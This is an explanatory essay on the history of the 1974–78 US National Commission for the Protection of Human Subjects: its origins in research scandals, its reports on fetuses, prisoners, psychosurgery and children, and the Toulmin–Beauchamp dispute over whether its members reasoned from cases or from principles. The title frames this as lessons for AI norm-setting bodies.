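# Bioethics commissions that agreed on cases while disagreeing on moral theory, and what AI norm-setting bodies can learn from them

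## What was the National Commission, and what was it asked to do?

The United States government appointed the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research in 1974 to work out ethical rules for research on human beings. It had eleven members, most of them academics, and sat until 1978. Staff of the later Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues wrote that people generally view it as the first national bioethics commission. Most of its recommendations became federal regulations, and its Belmont Report, a short statement of three principles, is still a standard text for people who review research.

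Philosophers remember the commission because its members came close to agreement on very detailed rules despite fundamentally conflicting moral and religious views. Albert Jonsen, a commissioner, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for the commission, concluded that people can often agree on what to do in a case without agreeing on why. Anyone who hopes to reach similar agreement, including the people now writing norms for artificial intelligence, needs to know how much of the commission's success came from its method and how much from its circumstances, which began with a run of scandals.

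### Why Congress acted

In July 1972 the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent decades observing untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. A treatment had been in wide use since the mid-1940s, according to the Schlager Group's edition of the *Final Report of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel*, but the men did not get it. Many of their wives and infants caught the disease. A government advisory panel reported in April 1973 and, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Setting the Stage* (1994), recommended a permanent body to regulate research on human subjects. Congress instead created a temporary body that could only advise.

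Two older cases also weighed on the debate. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers deliberately infected some of the children with hepatitis. Saul Krugman, who led the work, was still defending it in a paper he submitted in 1985, arguing that hepatitis affected virtually every child there and that it was essential to learn the natural course of the disease. At the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, in 1963, physicians injected live cancer cells into chronically ill patients without telling them what the cells were. A Missouri Western State University history of research ethics traces the 1974 law to Senate hearings on Tuskegee and other alleged abuses. Jonsen qualified that account in *Albert Jonsen*, a 2004 oral history interview recorded by the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). He said some people think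 the government formed the commission to deal with Tuskegee, but the earlier panel had already done that. Tuskegee was still "a constant echo" in the commissioners' thinking, an example they could compare with other research.

The other impetus was abortion. After the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in *Roe v. Wade* in January 1973, opponents of the ruling turned their attention to experiments on fetuses before or after an abortion. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organization that supports abortion rights, describes the issue as a weapon that right-to-life leaders seized upon. They argued that such research dehumanizes unborn children and makes abortion seem legitimate. Feelings were so strong that prosecutors indicted scientists under an 1814 grave-robbing statute over a study of how antibiotics given to pregnant women had affected their aborted fetuses. The case was dismissed,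 according to the Institute of Medicine's *Fetal Research and Applications* (1994).

In 1973 the House voted 354 to 9 to permanently ban federally supported research on any fetus outside the uterus with a beating heart, and the Senate passed a temporary ban on research in connection with an abortion. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Research on the Fetus* (1975) reports that a conference committee took the Senate's approach and imposed a moratorium until the new commission had made its recommendations. In effect, Congress left a dispute it could not settle to eleven appointees. One of them, the law professor David Louisell, complained that the reasoning of the Supreme Court's abortion decisions had given the commission "an all but impossible task" (Louisell 1977, in *National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects*).

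### The members and how they worked

President Nixon signed the *National Research Act* on July 12, 1974. Title II required the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare to choose the commission's eleven members from medicine, law, ethics, theology, the sciences, philosophy, the humanities, health administration, government, and public affairs. Exactly five, one short of a majority, had to be people who did or had done research on human subjects. The Secretary had to consider names from the National Academy of Sciences, among others. Members served for the life of the commission and elected their own chairman.

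The law specified members' professions but not their moral or religious views, so any variety of outlook on the commission came from the Secretary's choices. Jonsen could only guess why he was appointed. He told OHRP that he was one of two professors of medical ethics at American medical schools and was at the time a Roman Catholic priest, though one with a doctorate from Yale.

The Institute of Medicine's *Past Commissions and Advisory Boards* (1995) lists the commission's members as five scientists, three lawyers, two ethicists and a social worker. The scientists were Joseph Brady, Robert Cooke, Donald Seldin, Eliot Stellar and the chairman, Kenneth Ryan, who was chief of staff at the Boston Hospital for Women. The lawyers were Patricia King, Louisell and Robert Turtle. The ethicists were Jonsen and Karen Lebacqz, who taught Christian ethics at the Pacific School of Religion. The social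 worker was Dorothy Height, president of the National Council of Negro Women.

Secretary Caspar Weinberger swore in the commissioners on December 3, 1974. The law gave them four months from the start of the next month to report on fetal research, so their deadline was April 30, 1975. Thirty years later, Jonsen misremembered the limit as ninety days. They delivered their recommendations on May 21, three weeks late. Jonsen thought the deadline helped because it left them no time to wonder what they were supposed to do.

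For the fetal report, the commissioners had an executive director, a staff director and eight professional staff. They paid Yale, Columbia and the Battelle laboratories to survey fetal research, its medical uses, and the signs of fetal viability and death. Eight ethicists and philosophers wrote papers for them, including the Jesuit Richard McCormick, the Protestant Paul Ramsey and Seymour Siegel of the Jewish Theological Seminary. Toulmin then analysed the views presented and identified where they agreed and disagreed.

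The commissioners did much of the drafting themselves. Members wrote sections, the others criticized them, and the drafters revised them. Jonsen also sat on the successor body, the President's Commission of 1980 to 1983, where staff wrote all the reports. He considered the National Commission's practice rare among federal bodies. The practice matters for the question of agreement because people who have argued over each other's sentences understand better what they are endorsing.

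The Commission's meetings were open to the public, and the seven devoted mainly to fetal research were well attended. At a public hearing in February 1975, twenty-three witnesses testified, some on behalf of research or religious organizations and others as concerned citizens. In March, the commissioners questioned several of the ethicists at a round table.

### The mandate and the reports

Congress chose the Commission's subjects and decided which were most urgent. Its broadest instruction was to "identify the basic ethical principles" that should underlie research on human subjects, develop guidelines for applying them, and recommend administrative action to the Secretary. The commissioners had to consider where medical practice ends and research begins, how to weigh risks against benefits, how to select subjects, and what informed consent means in different settings. They also had to consider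 how to monitor institutional review boards (IRBs), the local committees that must approve research on human subjects. The law that gave these instructions also required every institution applying for a federal health research grant to have an IRB.

Congress also told the commissioners to study consent by children, prisoners, and the "institutionalized mentally infirm", meaning patients in institutions who had mental illness, intellectual disability, senility or similar impairments. They had to recommend policy on living fetuses and on psychosurgery, which is brain surgery intended to change behavior or emotion. They also had to conduct a separate "special study" of the ethical, social and legal implications of advances in biomedical research and technology.

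The commission could not make law, but the Secretary had to respond to its recommendations on these research topics. He had to publish each one within 60 days of receiving it, invite comment, and decide within a further 180 days whether to act on it. If he declined, he had to publish his reasons.

Congress gave the commission 24 months for everything except the report on fetal research, but the work took nearly four years. The ten reports on the Institute of Medicine's list appear below in order of date, each with the instruction it addressed.

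| Year | Report | Instruction in the 1974 Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Research on the Fetus | Policy on living fetuses, within four months |
| 1976 | Research Involving Prisoners | Consent by prisoners |
| 1977 | Psychosurgery | Use of and need for psychosurgery |
| 1977 | Disclosure of Research Information Under the Freedom of Information Act | None by name |
| 1977 | Research Involving Children | Consent by children |
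| 1978 | Research Involving Those Institutionalized as Mentally Infirm | Consent by institutionalized patients |
| 1978 | Institutional Review Boards | Monitoring of IRBs |
| 1978 | Ethical Guidelines for Delivery of Health Services by DHEW | Use of the same principles in federal health services |
| 1978 | The Belmont Report | Basic ethical principles |
| 1978 | Special Study: Implications of Advances in Biomedical and Behavioral Research | Special study |

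Jonsen's own count was fifteen very long reports, which may include some of the appendix volumes. He told his interviewer that the statement of principles, for which people now remember the commission, was "just a small piece" of the work. The commissioners first sketched it at a four-day retreat about halfway through, then spent two more years cutting it down while they wrote rules on particular kinds of research. The reports on fetuses, prisoners, psychosurgery and children all came before the Belmont Report, so the dates don't support the impression a reader may get from starting with that report, that the group agreed on principles and then deduced the rules.

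### The moral outlooks in the room

The commission's discussion drew on several moral traditions that give different accounts of what makes an act right. The members did not each represent one tradition, and most people's moral views are mixtures. One question that shows the differences fairly well is whether a researcher may take a little blood from a healthy five-year-old, who gains nothing by it, to help other children.

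Utilitarians judge an act by its effect on total well-being, counting everyone equally. They give a pinprick little weight against preventing a disease, and they value consent because people are harmed when researchers ignore it. Followers of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, start from respect for persons, which forbids using anyone merely as a means to other people's ends. Even a pinprick troubles them because the child cannot consent.

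Catholic natural law is the view that people can discover by reason, without scripture, what is good for human beings given their nature, such as life, health, knowledge and family. On this view, certain acts against those goods, like deliberately killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the benefit. A natural lawyer might ask whether the child shares in the common good that the research serves, and whether parents may volunteer her for it. Protestant ethics is more varied. Its writers tend to begin from scripture and the duties of faithfulness and love that people owe one another under God, so a Protestant might ask whether the adults are being faithful to a child in their care. Secular humanists base morality on human dignity and welfare without appeal to God, and can lean toward Kant or the utilitarians.

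Although their outlooks differed, the people who held these views already opposed the argument that benefit to society can excuse overriding a research subject's rights before they began. Jonsen recalled that the writers on research ethics whom the commissioners knew, including Ramsey, were set on repudiating it. He called the argument "crass social utilitarianism" and considered its rejection the most fundamental reform of the period.

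### What it means for such a group to agree

Many onlookers expected the commission to be a confusion of conflicting views. Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, reports that one of them joked that the country would now see "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote". Toulmin had heard that the remark appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but he could not find it in the journal's files. The joke assumes that people who disagree on principle can settle matters only by voting. *The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin, 1995) distinguishes more possibilities.

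In complete consensus, members agree on both the conclusion and the reasons for it. For example, everyone on a hospital committee might hold that doctors must tell a patient the diagnosis because the patient has a right to run his own life. Benjamin expects this to be uncommon, since people rarely send a question to a committee unless they already disagree about it. It is more likely at the end of a discussion than at the start if the problem is so new that nobody arrived with a fixed position.

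Overlapping consensus is agreement on a conclusion from different premises. A Catholic and a utilitarian may both forbid an experiment that would blind its subjects, the Catholic because it mutilates a human being and the utilitarian because the suffering outweighs the benefit. The political philosopher John Rawls coined the term for agreement on a conception of justice that citizens of many faiths and philosophies can each support for their own reasons. Benjamin extends it to committees, citing the National Commission, whose members, by Toulmin's account, agreed on conclusions but not on the reasons for them.

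A signed report looks the same whether the members reached a compromise or an overlapping consensus. In the 1980s, a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock included members who thought the human embryo had the full standing of a person and members who thought it did not. The committee recommended that the law permit embryo research up to fourteen days after fertilization and forbid it afterwards. Members could endorse that limit for the committee while privately believing that a different limit was right. To tell a compromise from an overlapping consensus, one would have to ask each member whether she thinks the recommendation is correct or only the best the group could do.

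When even compromise fails, a committee can still take a majority vote. For example, members deadlocked between two consent forms might all prefer either form to none, and so agree to vote and stand by the result. Benjamin adds that if some members never agreed to settle the matter by vote, the committee cannot fairly present the outcome as its own, only as the view of those who voted for it.

In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced another term, "incompletely theorized agreement," mainly to describe judges. In such an agreement, people accept an outcome, often along with a modest reason for it, without agreeing on the general theory that would justify it. Three judges may rule for the same tenant because the landlord broke his promise, and never discuss why promises bind. Unlike the parties to Rawls's overlapping consensus, they need not have connected the ruling to a full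 moral outlook of their own. Some may not have one, and others may not state theirs. Sunstein also recognized the reverse, in which people endorse an abstraction such as equality but disagree about what it requires in a given case.

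## What did the commission decide about fetuses, prisoners, children and psychosurgery?

The commissioners wrote their most detailed rules in the reports on fetuses, prisoners, psychosurgery and children. In each report they had to say which procedures the government should permit, on what conditions, and who should settle doubtful cases. They adopted many of the rules unanimously and at least one by a one-vote margin. When they could not agree on a question, they sometimes agreed on who should decide it.

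### Fetuses

Congress had asked whether the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare should support any research on living fetuses and, if so, in what circumstances. The commissioners first drew on a review of more than 3,000 scientific papers. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects reported that most of the studies aimed to help a fetus in danger or to learn how fetuses normally develop. Some required no procedures beyond those doctors were already performing. For example, researchers worked out the normal enzyme levels in fetal cells largely from fluid that doctors removed as a routine part of abortions. That work made it possible to detect many inherited diseases before birth through amniocentesis, in which a doctor passes a needle through the mother's abdomen to draw off some of the fluid around the fetus. The commissioners concluded that research of these kinds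 had not broken accepted ethical standards, although they acknowledged some abuses in the field.

Two other kinds of research had caused the alarm. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who wrote one of the commission's background papers, described them in a 2004 OHRP interview, *LeRoy Walters*. In one, investigators gave drugs or radioactive tracers to women who were about to have abortions, reasoning that the fetus had only a few days left in the womb and no future person would suffer. The antibiotic study that led to the grave-robbing indictments was of this kind. In the other, investigators experimented on fetuses that had come out of the womb alive. Walters remembered a Scandinavian study in which investigators decapitated such fetuses.

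The commissioners separated therapeutic research, which aims to improve the subject's health, from nontherapeutic research, which does not. They wanted the government to encourage therapeutic research. They limited nontherapeutic research to "minimal or no risk" to the fetus, and admitted that doctors would disagree about what counts as minimal. They voted as follows on the main recommendations:

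| What the recommendation covers | Main limits | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic research on the fetus | The mother consents and the father does not object | Unanimous |
| Therapeutic research on the pregnant woman | She consents; risk to the fetus is as low as her health needs allow | Unanimous |
| Nontherapeutic research on a fetus in the womb, apart from abortion | Minimal or no risk; important knowledge that researchers cannot get otherwise; earlier work on animals and non-pregnant people; the father does not object | Unanimous |
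| The same research before a planned abortion | The same limits, with national review of problem cases | 8 to 1 |
| Nontherapeutic research during an abortion, or on a living fetus too immature to survive | Under 20 weeks; no significant change to the abortion for research alone; no intrusion that alters how long the fetus lives | 8 to 1 |
| Nontherapeutic research on an infant that might survive | No additional risk | Unanimous |
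| Doctors' advice on whether, when or how to have an abortion | The research must not determine it | 6 to 2 |
| The moratorium on fetal research | Lift it immediately | 9 to 1 |

The commissioners disagreed most about what a planned abortion changes. They all accepted that a fetus whose mother has decided on abortion deserves the same protection as one that will be carried to term. Some took this to mean that researchers may do nothing to the first that they would not do to the second. Others said that equal protection means the same limit on risk for both, and that the same procedure can be riskier for one than for the other. Suppose a drug crosses the placenta and would injure a fetus two months after the injection. If the abortion happens within two weeks, the injury never occurs. On this view, the risk is minimal for one fetus and serious for the other, even allowing for the possibility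 that the woman changes her mind.

The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about the studies that had caused the alarm. The commissioners wrote a single rule using the words "minimal or no risk" and sent the problem cases to a national review body that would meet in public. The 8 to 1 vote therefore reflects less agreement than it seems to. The majority agreed on who should decide about the drug, but some of them would have decided differently.

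The commissioners were more evenly divided over the father's role. For nontherapeutic research directed at the pregnant woman, they voted 8 to 1 to let him veto her participation when abortion was not at issue. When the couple expected an abortion, they voted 5 to 4 to keep the veto. The argument for the veto was that he might be responsible for the child if she carried it to term, but several members thought the woman's consent should be enough.

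The commissioners reasoned that once an abortion has begun, research cannot cause the fetus lifelong injury, so risk matters less and respect for a dying subject matters more. They therefore forbade researchers to alter how long the fetus lives. They knew of no well-documented survival of an infant who was both under 24 weeks and under 600 grams, but they set the limit at 20 weeks because doctors sometimes misjudge the length of a pregnancy and might deliver an infant who could survive.

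The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1975) published the report and its own response in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal of rules and notices, on August 8, 1975. The moratorium ended after about a year.

### Prisoners

American researchers rarely used prisoners in studies that could not benefit them until the Second World War, when large numbers of inmates volunteered for research on infectious diseases that afflicted the armed forces. People thought this praiseworthy. After the war, new requirements for testing the safety of drugs increased the demand for subjects. By the 1970s, according to the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976), most of this research was phase 1 testing, in which researchers give a drug to people for the first time, using healthy volunteers, to find out whether it is toxic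 and what dose is safe. Other researchers had studied how radiation affects prisoners' reproductive function. At a federal center in Kentucky, researchers had tested whether new painkillers were addictive by giving them to inmates who had abused narcotics.

The commissioners had to decide whether to allow, restrict or end research on prisoners. Drug companies wanted it to continue. *Prisoners as Research Subjects*, an encyclopedia article, cites an industry survey that found at least 3,600 American prisoners had been the first humans to take a new drug by 1975. The president of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association testified to the commission that there were few alternatives to using prisoners. The department was also enthusiastic about prison research at the time.

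Commissioners and staff visited four prisons and two outside research facilities that used prisoners, and interviewed inmates who had taken part in research and others who had not. They also held a public hearing and commissioned a survey of investigators and prisoners at five prisons. According to the National Academies, inmates often agreed to take part hoping for better living conditions or a better chance of probation or parole. Yet nearly all of the participants believed they had volunteered freely and wanted the research to continue.

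The commissioners did not think that settled the matter. A man who volunteers because the research ward is cleaner and safer than his cell has made a choice, but the state is responsible for the conditions in his cell, and the worse they are, the more easily researchers can recruit him. In *Prison Research*, Branson (1977) identifies the commission's central question as whether prisoners can truly make voluntary decisions about research.

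The commissioners approved two kinds of research on prisoners with ordinary safeguards. The first was the study of prisons, prisoners, and the causes and effects of imprisonment, if it carried no more than minimal risk or inconvenience. The second was the study of practices that had a reasonable probability of improving the prisoner's own health or well-being. They would allow other research, including phase 1 tests, only if the head of the responsible federal agency, after consulting a national ethical review body, certified that it met an important need, that there were compelling reasons to use prisoners, and that involving them was fair. The agency head would also have to certify that the volunteers had a high degree of freedom and that the prison was highly open to outsiders.

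The commissioners then set minimum requirements for that last condition. The prison had to provide adequate living conditions and an effective way for inmates to pursue grievances, keep research participation separate from parole decisions, and accept public scrutiny. Their standards for living conditions included single cells for inmates who wanted them and a population within the prison's capacity. In effect, the rule depended more on the prison than on the experiment, since a drug company could redesign its study to lower the risk but could not stop overcrowding or reform the parole board. The commissioners wrote that they had not found the required degree of freedom and openness in the prisons they had investigated, so they knew their conditions would block this research for the time being.

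In January 1977 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1977) published the commission's prisoner report, asked for comments by March 15, and said that it intended to issue final rules. Tom Beauchamp, the staff philosopher who drafted most of the Belmont Report, said in OHRP's *Tom Beauchamp*, a 2004 interview, that he had never favored the prisoner report and still disliked the rules on prisoner research.

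### Psychosurgery

Congress wanted to know whether psychosurgery was needed and when, if ever, doctors should perform it. The operation had a bad reputation because of the lobotomies of the 1940s and 1950s. Critics feared that the authorities would use newer versions to subdue prisoners, difficult children and mental patients, and a ban was a real possibility.

The commissioners decided against banning psychosurgery mainly because of what they learned about patients. They paid two research teams to examine people who had undergone various forms of it. More than half had improved significantly, and the teams found little evidence that the newer operations had damaged patients' minds. Some patients were no better, and a few were worse. The evidence was modest, since the teams examined a few dozen people and had no randomized control group. But it was enough to undermine the case for a ban that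 would apply even to severely ill people for whom other treatments had failed.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977) summarizes the resulting recommendation that surgeons use psychosurgery only to meet an individual patient's health needs. This ruled out operating on someone to make him easier for an institution to manage. Until researchers had shown a procedure to be safe and effective, only hospitals with a department-approved review board for psychosurgery would be allowed to perform it. For each patient, the board would have to be satisfied that the surgeon was competent, a proper assessment supported the operation, doctors would evaluate the patient before and afterwards, and the patient had given informed consent.

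The commission added safeguards for prisoners, minors and patients in mental institutions. A national board had to find that the procedure had a demonstrable benefit for the patient's disorder, and a court had to be involved if the patient was a child or could not give valid consent. The commission grouped the three together because they all lived under someone else's authority.

George Annas, a lawyer and bioethicist, was surprised that a body set up to protect research subjects ended up promoting what he considered a highly experimental procedure. In *Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery*, he objected to the report's definition of psychosurgery, which included brain operations for the relief of pain. He argued that only this made a favorable result possible, since few people oppose operations for pain. The objection weakens the commission's evidence, because relief of a patient's pain is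 little evidence that surgery is a good treatment for aggression or obsession. It matters less for the safeguards, because the commission's rules would still require a review board to approve the operation for each patient, whatever the diagnosis.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1978) responded in November 1978 and described a different obstacle. Only research could properly establish whether psychosurgery was safe and effective, but virtually all American operations took place in private practice, which a federal research agency does not control.

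### Children

The commissioners believed that a ban on research with children would harm children. Some childhood diseases have no adult or animal equivalent, and doctors cannot work out a baby's treatment by scaling down an adult's. An infant given fluids in proportion to adult needs, for example, would get disastrously wrong amounts. Routine care can also be dangerous when nobody has studied it, and doctors had needed research to learn how much oxygen newborns could safely receive. But children cannot give informed consent, and some writers, notably Paul Ramsey, concluded that nobody should enroll a child in research unless the child was likely to benefit directly.

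In *Research Involving Children* (1977), the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects recommended that researchers give stronger justification and get agreement from more people as the risk to the child rises. At every level of risk, the science must be sound and significant. Where appropriate, researchers must work with animals and adults first, and with older children before infants. They should use the safest procedures that will answer the question, including using blood already being drawn for a diagnosis when they can. They must protect the family's privacy and choose subjects fairly, without turning to orphanages because the children there are easy to reach.

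The first category, minimal risk, covers research that carries no more risk than healthy children normally meet in daily life or at a routine medical or psychological examination. The commissioners' examples included routine immunization, modest changes of diet, blood and urine samples, and most questionnaires. A questionnaire can exceed the limit, for instance if it causes great anxiety or if the answers will go to someone who may use them against the child. An IRB may approve minimal-risk research if the general conditions hold and there are proper arrangements for permission. The commissioners argued that parents already choose activities for their children that involve some risk and no particular benefit.

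**More than minimal risk, with direct benefit.** In the second category, the risk comes from a procedure that may help the child, such as an experimental treatment for a serious illness after all available treatments have failed. The expected benefit must justify the risk, and the balance must be at least as good for the child as that of any available alternative. Boards should also consider what would happen if doctors did nothing.

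The board has to apply this test to each procedure separately. A promising drug can justify its own side effects and the blood tests needed to take it safely, but not an additional biopsy that serves only the research. Without this rule, investigators could make almost any risky procedure acceptable by attaching it to a treatment.

**A minor increase over minimal risk, without direct benefit.** The third rung gave the commissioners the most trouble. Beauchamp (2006), in *Children and Clinical Research*, recalled that their deliberations kept grinding to a halt over it for about a year. One side warned that tight limits would bring pediatric research to a standstill, and the other that loose ones would exploit children for the sake of science. Most commissioners were somewhere in between and reluctant to choose. They eventually noted that parents routinely let children ski and play contact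 sports, where the risk is more than minimal and the benefit is questionable, and agreed to allow such research on three conditions:

1. The risk is only a minor increase over minimal risk.
2. The procedure is reasonably similar to what the children already experience, or can expect to, because of their condition. A child who has been through something like it has a better idea of what she is agreeing to.
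3. The research is likely to produce knowledge of vital importance for understanding or treating the children's own disorder.

Healthy children cannot take part under these conditions because they have no disorder to study. The commissioners adopted this recommendation by 9 votes to 2, with Robert Cooke and Robert Turtle dissenting. They adopted the other nine recommendations on children unanimously.

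**Research that fits no class.** Some proposals fail all three tests but still seem too important to abandon. The commissioners gave the example of an approaching epidemic, when researchers might need to expose children to more than the usual risk to learn whether a vaccine was safe for them and at what dose. They set out a procedure for deciding such cases as they arose, rather than ruling on them in advance.

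The local board must first find that the research offers a chance to understand, prevent or alleviate a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. The proposal then goes to a national ethical advisory board and to the Secretary of the responsible department, and the public can comment. The national board and the Secretary may find that the research fits one of the lower categories. Otherwise they must find that the problem is serious, that the research would not violate respect for persons, beneficence or justice, and that the general conditions and the rules on permission are met. Researchers still cannot begin until Congress has been notified and has had time to act, a safeguard David Louisell had insisted on.

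The commissioners spoke of parents' "permission" and children's "assent" because people can consent only for themselves. One parent's permission would normally be enough for the first two categories of research, while the third and fourth usually required both parents' permission. From the age of seven, the child had to assent as well. A child of any age could refuse, and the refusal was binding unless the research offered her an important direct benefit that she could not get elsewhere. Boards could waive parental permission where it would not protect the child, as in a study of abused children, if they substituted another safeguard. Wards of the state could take part in research in the third and fourth categories only in special circumstances, with an advocate to act as a parent would.

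Some hypothetical studies show how the ladder works. Suppose first that researchers want a small blood sample from each of two hundred healthy five-year-olds to establish normal iron levels. Blood samples are on the commission's list of examples, so a board could approve the study as minimal risk with one parent's permission. A five-year-old need not assent, but if she objects, the researchers cannot take her blood. The rules thus give a definite answer to the question about the five-year-old, which a utilitarian, a Kantian and a natural lawyer would each approach differently.

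Another example is a trial of a new drug for children whose leukemia has returned after every standard treatment. The drug belongs on the second rung, and so do any spinal taps that doctors need to check that the dose is safe. One additional tap, done only to study how the cancer reaches the nervous system, would go on the third rung. These children have had spinal taps before, and the study concerns their own disease, so the board's main questions would be whether the additional risk is minor and whether the knowledge is vital. Both parents would have to agree. A nine-year-old's refusal of the additional tap would be final, but her parents could overrule her refusal of the drug if she could get it only in the trial.

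If the investigators then asked to perform the same spinal tap on the patients' healthy siblings for comparison, the board could not approve it, because the siblings have no leukemia and no experience of the procedure. The investigators would have to submit the request for national review or drop it.

A third team proposes to infect healthy ten-year-olds with a cold virus to see how immunity develops. This too fails the first three tests, and it would probably not reach the Secretary, because colds are not a grave problem and adults could be studied first. The commissioners meant the national review for emergencies and did not want it used to get around the other rules.

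### Which recommendations became regulations

Several of the commission's recommendations never became regulations, as Jonsen told OHRP. All but one of these four reports led to federal regulations, which are in Part 46 of Title 45 of the *Code of Federal Regulations* and govern research that the department conducts or supports.

The rules on fetuses came first, in August 1975, and kept the minimal-risk limit for nontherapeutic research in the womb. A national review was meant to settle the commissioners' dispute about planned abortions. The department set up an ethics advisory board for that review in the late 1970s but let the board lapse in 1980.

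The department's rules on prisoners followed in 1978 and were stricter than the commission's recommendations. They allowed the department to support roughly the two kinds of research that the commissioners had approved, along with research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners as a class. They did not allow it to support Phase 1 tests on healthy inmates, and they dropped the commission's exception, so no prison could qualify for the tests by improving its living conditions. However, the rules did not directly bind the drug companies that sponsored most of those tests.

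The children's ladder became a regulation in 1983 with all four rungs in place, including the one on which Cooke and Turtle had dissented. The department made some changes. It let review boards decide the age of assent instead of fixing it at seven, and it did not require notice to Congress before research on the top rung could begin. It also used a general definition of minimal risk that refers to the risks of daily life without specifying a healthy child's life. A board could therefore read the definition as allowing more risk to a sick child, whose daily life is already more dangerous, before the conditions of the third rung apply.

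The department never issued regulations on psychosurgery. It also never finished the rules it proposed in 1978 on research with patients in mental institutions, the subject of another of the commission's reports.

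## Did the commissioners reason from cases or from principles?

The commissioners published their rules on fetuses, prisoners and children before their statement of principles, but they could have been reasoning from principles they had not yet written down. Most of what outsiders know about their reasoning comes from people who were there, and two philosophers on the staff gave opposite accounts. Stephen Toulmin recalled that members settled cases first and looked for principles afterwards, while Tom Beauchamp recalled that principles guided the work throughout.

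### Toulmin's account

Toulmin, who worked for the commission at least half-time for most of four years, reported in his 1982 lecture that the members never split into scientists against non-scientists and came close to agreement on almost everything, including quite detailed recommendations. But this held only while they worked "taxonomically", taking the hard kinds of case one at a time and comparing each with kinds that were easier to judge.

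Toulmin illustrated the method with a study in which researchers want to inject a group of five-year-olds with an experimental vaccine. Countless other children might benefit, but only those in the group run the risk. A committee reasoning this way would start from situations that everyone understands. Routine immunization also carries a risk, but it protects the child who gets the injection. A blood sample taken for research does nothing for the child, but it is almost harmless. The committee would ask which of these the vaccine study resembles more, and what would have to change (earlier trials in adults, for instance) before it could treat the study the same way. Toulmin likened this to the common law, in which judges extended liability for injury step by step, first to negligence and later to strict liability.

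Even when the members disagreed, he wrote, they always knew what they disagreed about. They became confused only when each asked which principles justified the result. Then "the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles, the Humanists to Humanist principles", and so on. He had published nearly the same words a year earlier in "The Tyranny of Principles", and a National Academies chapter quotes that passage.

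The members were surer about the right consent procedure for research on five-year-olds than about the principles it was supposed to follow from. A doubtful premise cannot make a conclusion more certain than it already was, so Toulmin suspected that the principles served instead to let each member reconcile the group's conclusion with his or her other beliefs, such as those about God or human nature. He compared principles to corridors or curtain walls, which connect the parts of a building or enclose it without holding it up.

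Toulmin and Albert Jonsen developed the argument in *The Abuse of Casuistry*. Casuistry is the practice of settling a hard case by comparing it with clear cases of the same kind. Reichlin (2026), in *Etica dei principi?*, a study of Beauchamp's ethics, quotes their passage on the commission, in which they placed the "locus of certitude" in the members' shared perception of what was at stake in particular kinds of human situations. They argued that it could not have been a set of principles, because the members did not share one. Reichlin adds that, on Jonsen's reading, the Belmont Report drew its general ideas from conclusions the commissioners had already reached.

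Toulmin told the same story in a 2004 interview published by HHS, the federal health department. This time he said that perhaps two of the eleven members disagreed with the rest at the end of each topic. That is roughly right for most votes on fetuses and children, but not for the 5 to 4 vote on the father's veto. He was less accurate about Tuskegee, which he described as experiments in which Black patients were injected with cancerous substances, apparently confusing it with the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital case.

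### Beauchamp's account

Beauchamp joined the staff after the retreat where the commissioners chose their principles and spent the next two years writing the Belmont Report. Robert Levine, another staff member, wrote the section on the boundary between research and medical practice.

In 2006, Beauchamp told the President's Council on Bioethics, a later advisory body, that the Belmont principles were "in some respect present in every document" the commission published. He thought the report on children was the most important of those documents, and that the Belmont Report was "forged" in the debate over it. As he described it, both sides in the year-long deadlock over how much risk children could bear relied on general moral considerations. One side appealed to the good of children who would be sick in the future, and the other to the wrong of using people for the ends of science without their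 consent.

He conceded that the majority had reasoned heavily from public benefit, as the two dissenters complained. But he said the members had worried throughout that researchers found it too easy to justify experiments this way, and had included respect for persons and justice in their framework to limit such justifications. In his view, all seventeen volumes came down to how to balance these considerations.

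Beauchamp had also argued in the *Indiana Law Journal* that bioethics needs principles. He noted there that the commissioners struggled with principles from 1974 to 1978 because Congress had told them to. Karen Hanson, commenting on the article, endorsed his main point, that people who think they can reason about ethics without principles may misunderstand what they are doing. She gave some versions of casuistry as an example.

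The commissioners compared research on children with skiing. Both carry a similar level of risk and have a parent's permission, but a child skis for fun, and this kind of research is not fun. Anyone who treats the risk and the permission as relevant and the fun as irrelevant must already have a view about what matters, and that view looks a lot like a principle. Casuists can reply that experienced people see which features matter without a rule, as a good doctor recognizes an illness.

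Like Toulmin, Beauchamp had a stake in the matter. Shortly before he joined the staff, he had begun *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress, and it became the best-known defense of reasoning from principles. He told OHRP it was a myth that he and Childress had taken their framework from the commission. The book and the Belmont Report developed together, he said, and ideas from Childress entered the report, perhaps without the commissioners knowing their source. This makes the report's wording weaker evidence of how the commissioners themselves reasoned.

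### How the Belmont Report took shape

Before discussing principles, the commissioners asked five ethicists, including Childress, to write essays explaining what an ethical principle is and how to use one. In *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, a 1998 talk to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Jonsen recalled that Toulmin summarized the essays on the first night of the commissioners' retreat. The retreat took place in February 1976 at the Belmont conference center in Maryland, which gave the report its name.

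According to *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles*, Karen Lebacqz, one of the commission's two ethicists, proposed seven principles at the retreat:

1. Respect people's self-determination.
2. Benefit the individual subjects of research.
3. Benefit other people, now and in the future.
4. Minimize harm to the subjects.
5. Minimize harm to others as a consequence of the research.
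6. Distribute benefits and burdens justly.
7. Compensate people justly.

Toulmin, who five years later published an article against the tyranny of principles, proposed an eighth principle, the protection of the weak and powerless. Joseph Brady, a scientist on the commission, then reduced the list to three, including beneficence and freedom. The final report replaced "freedom" with "respect for persons".

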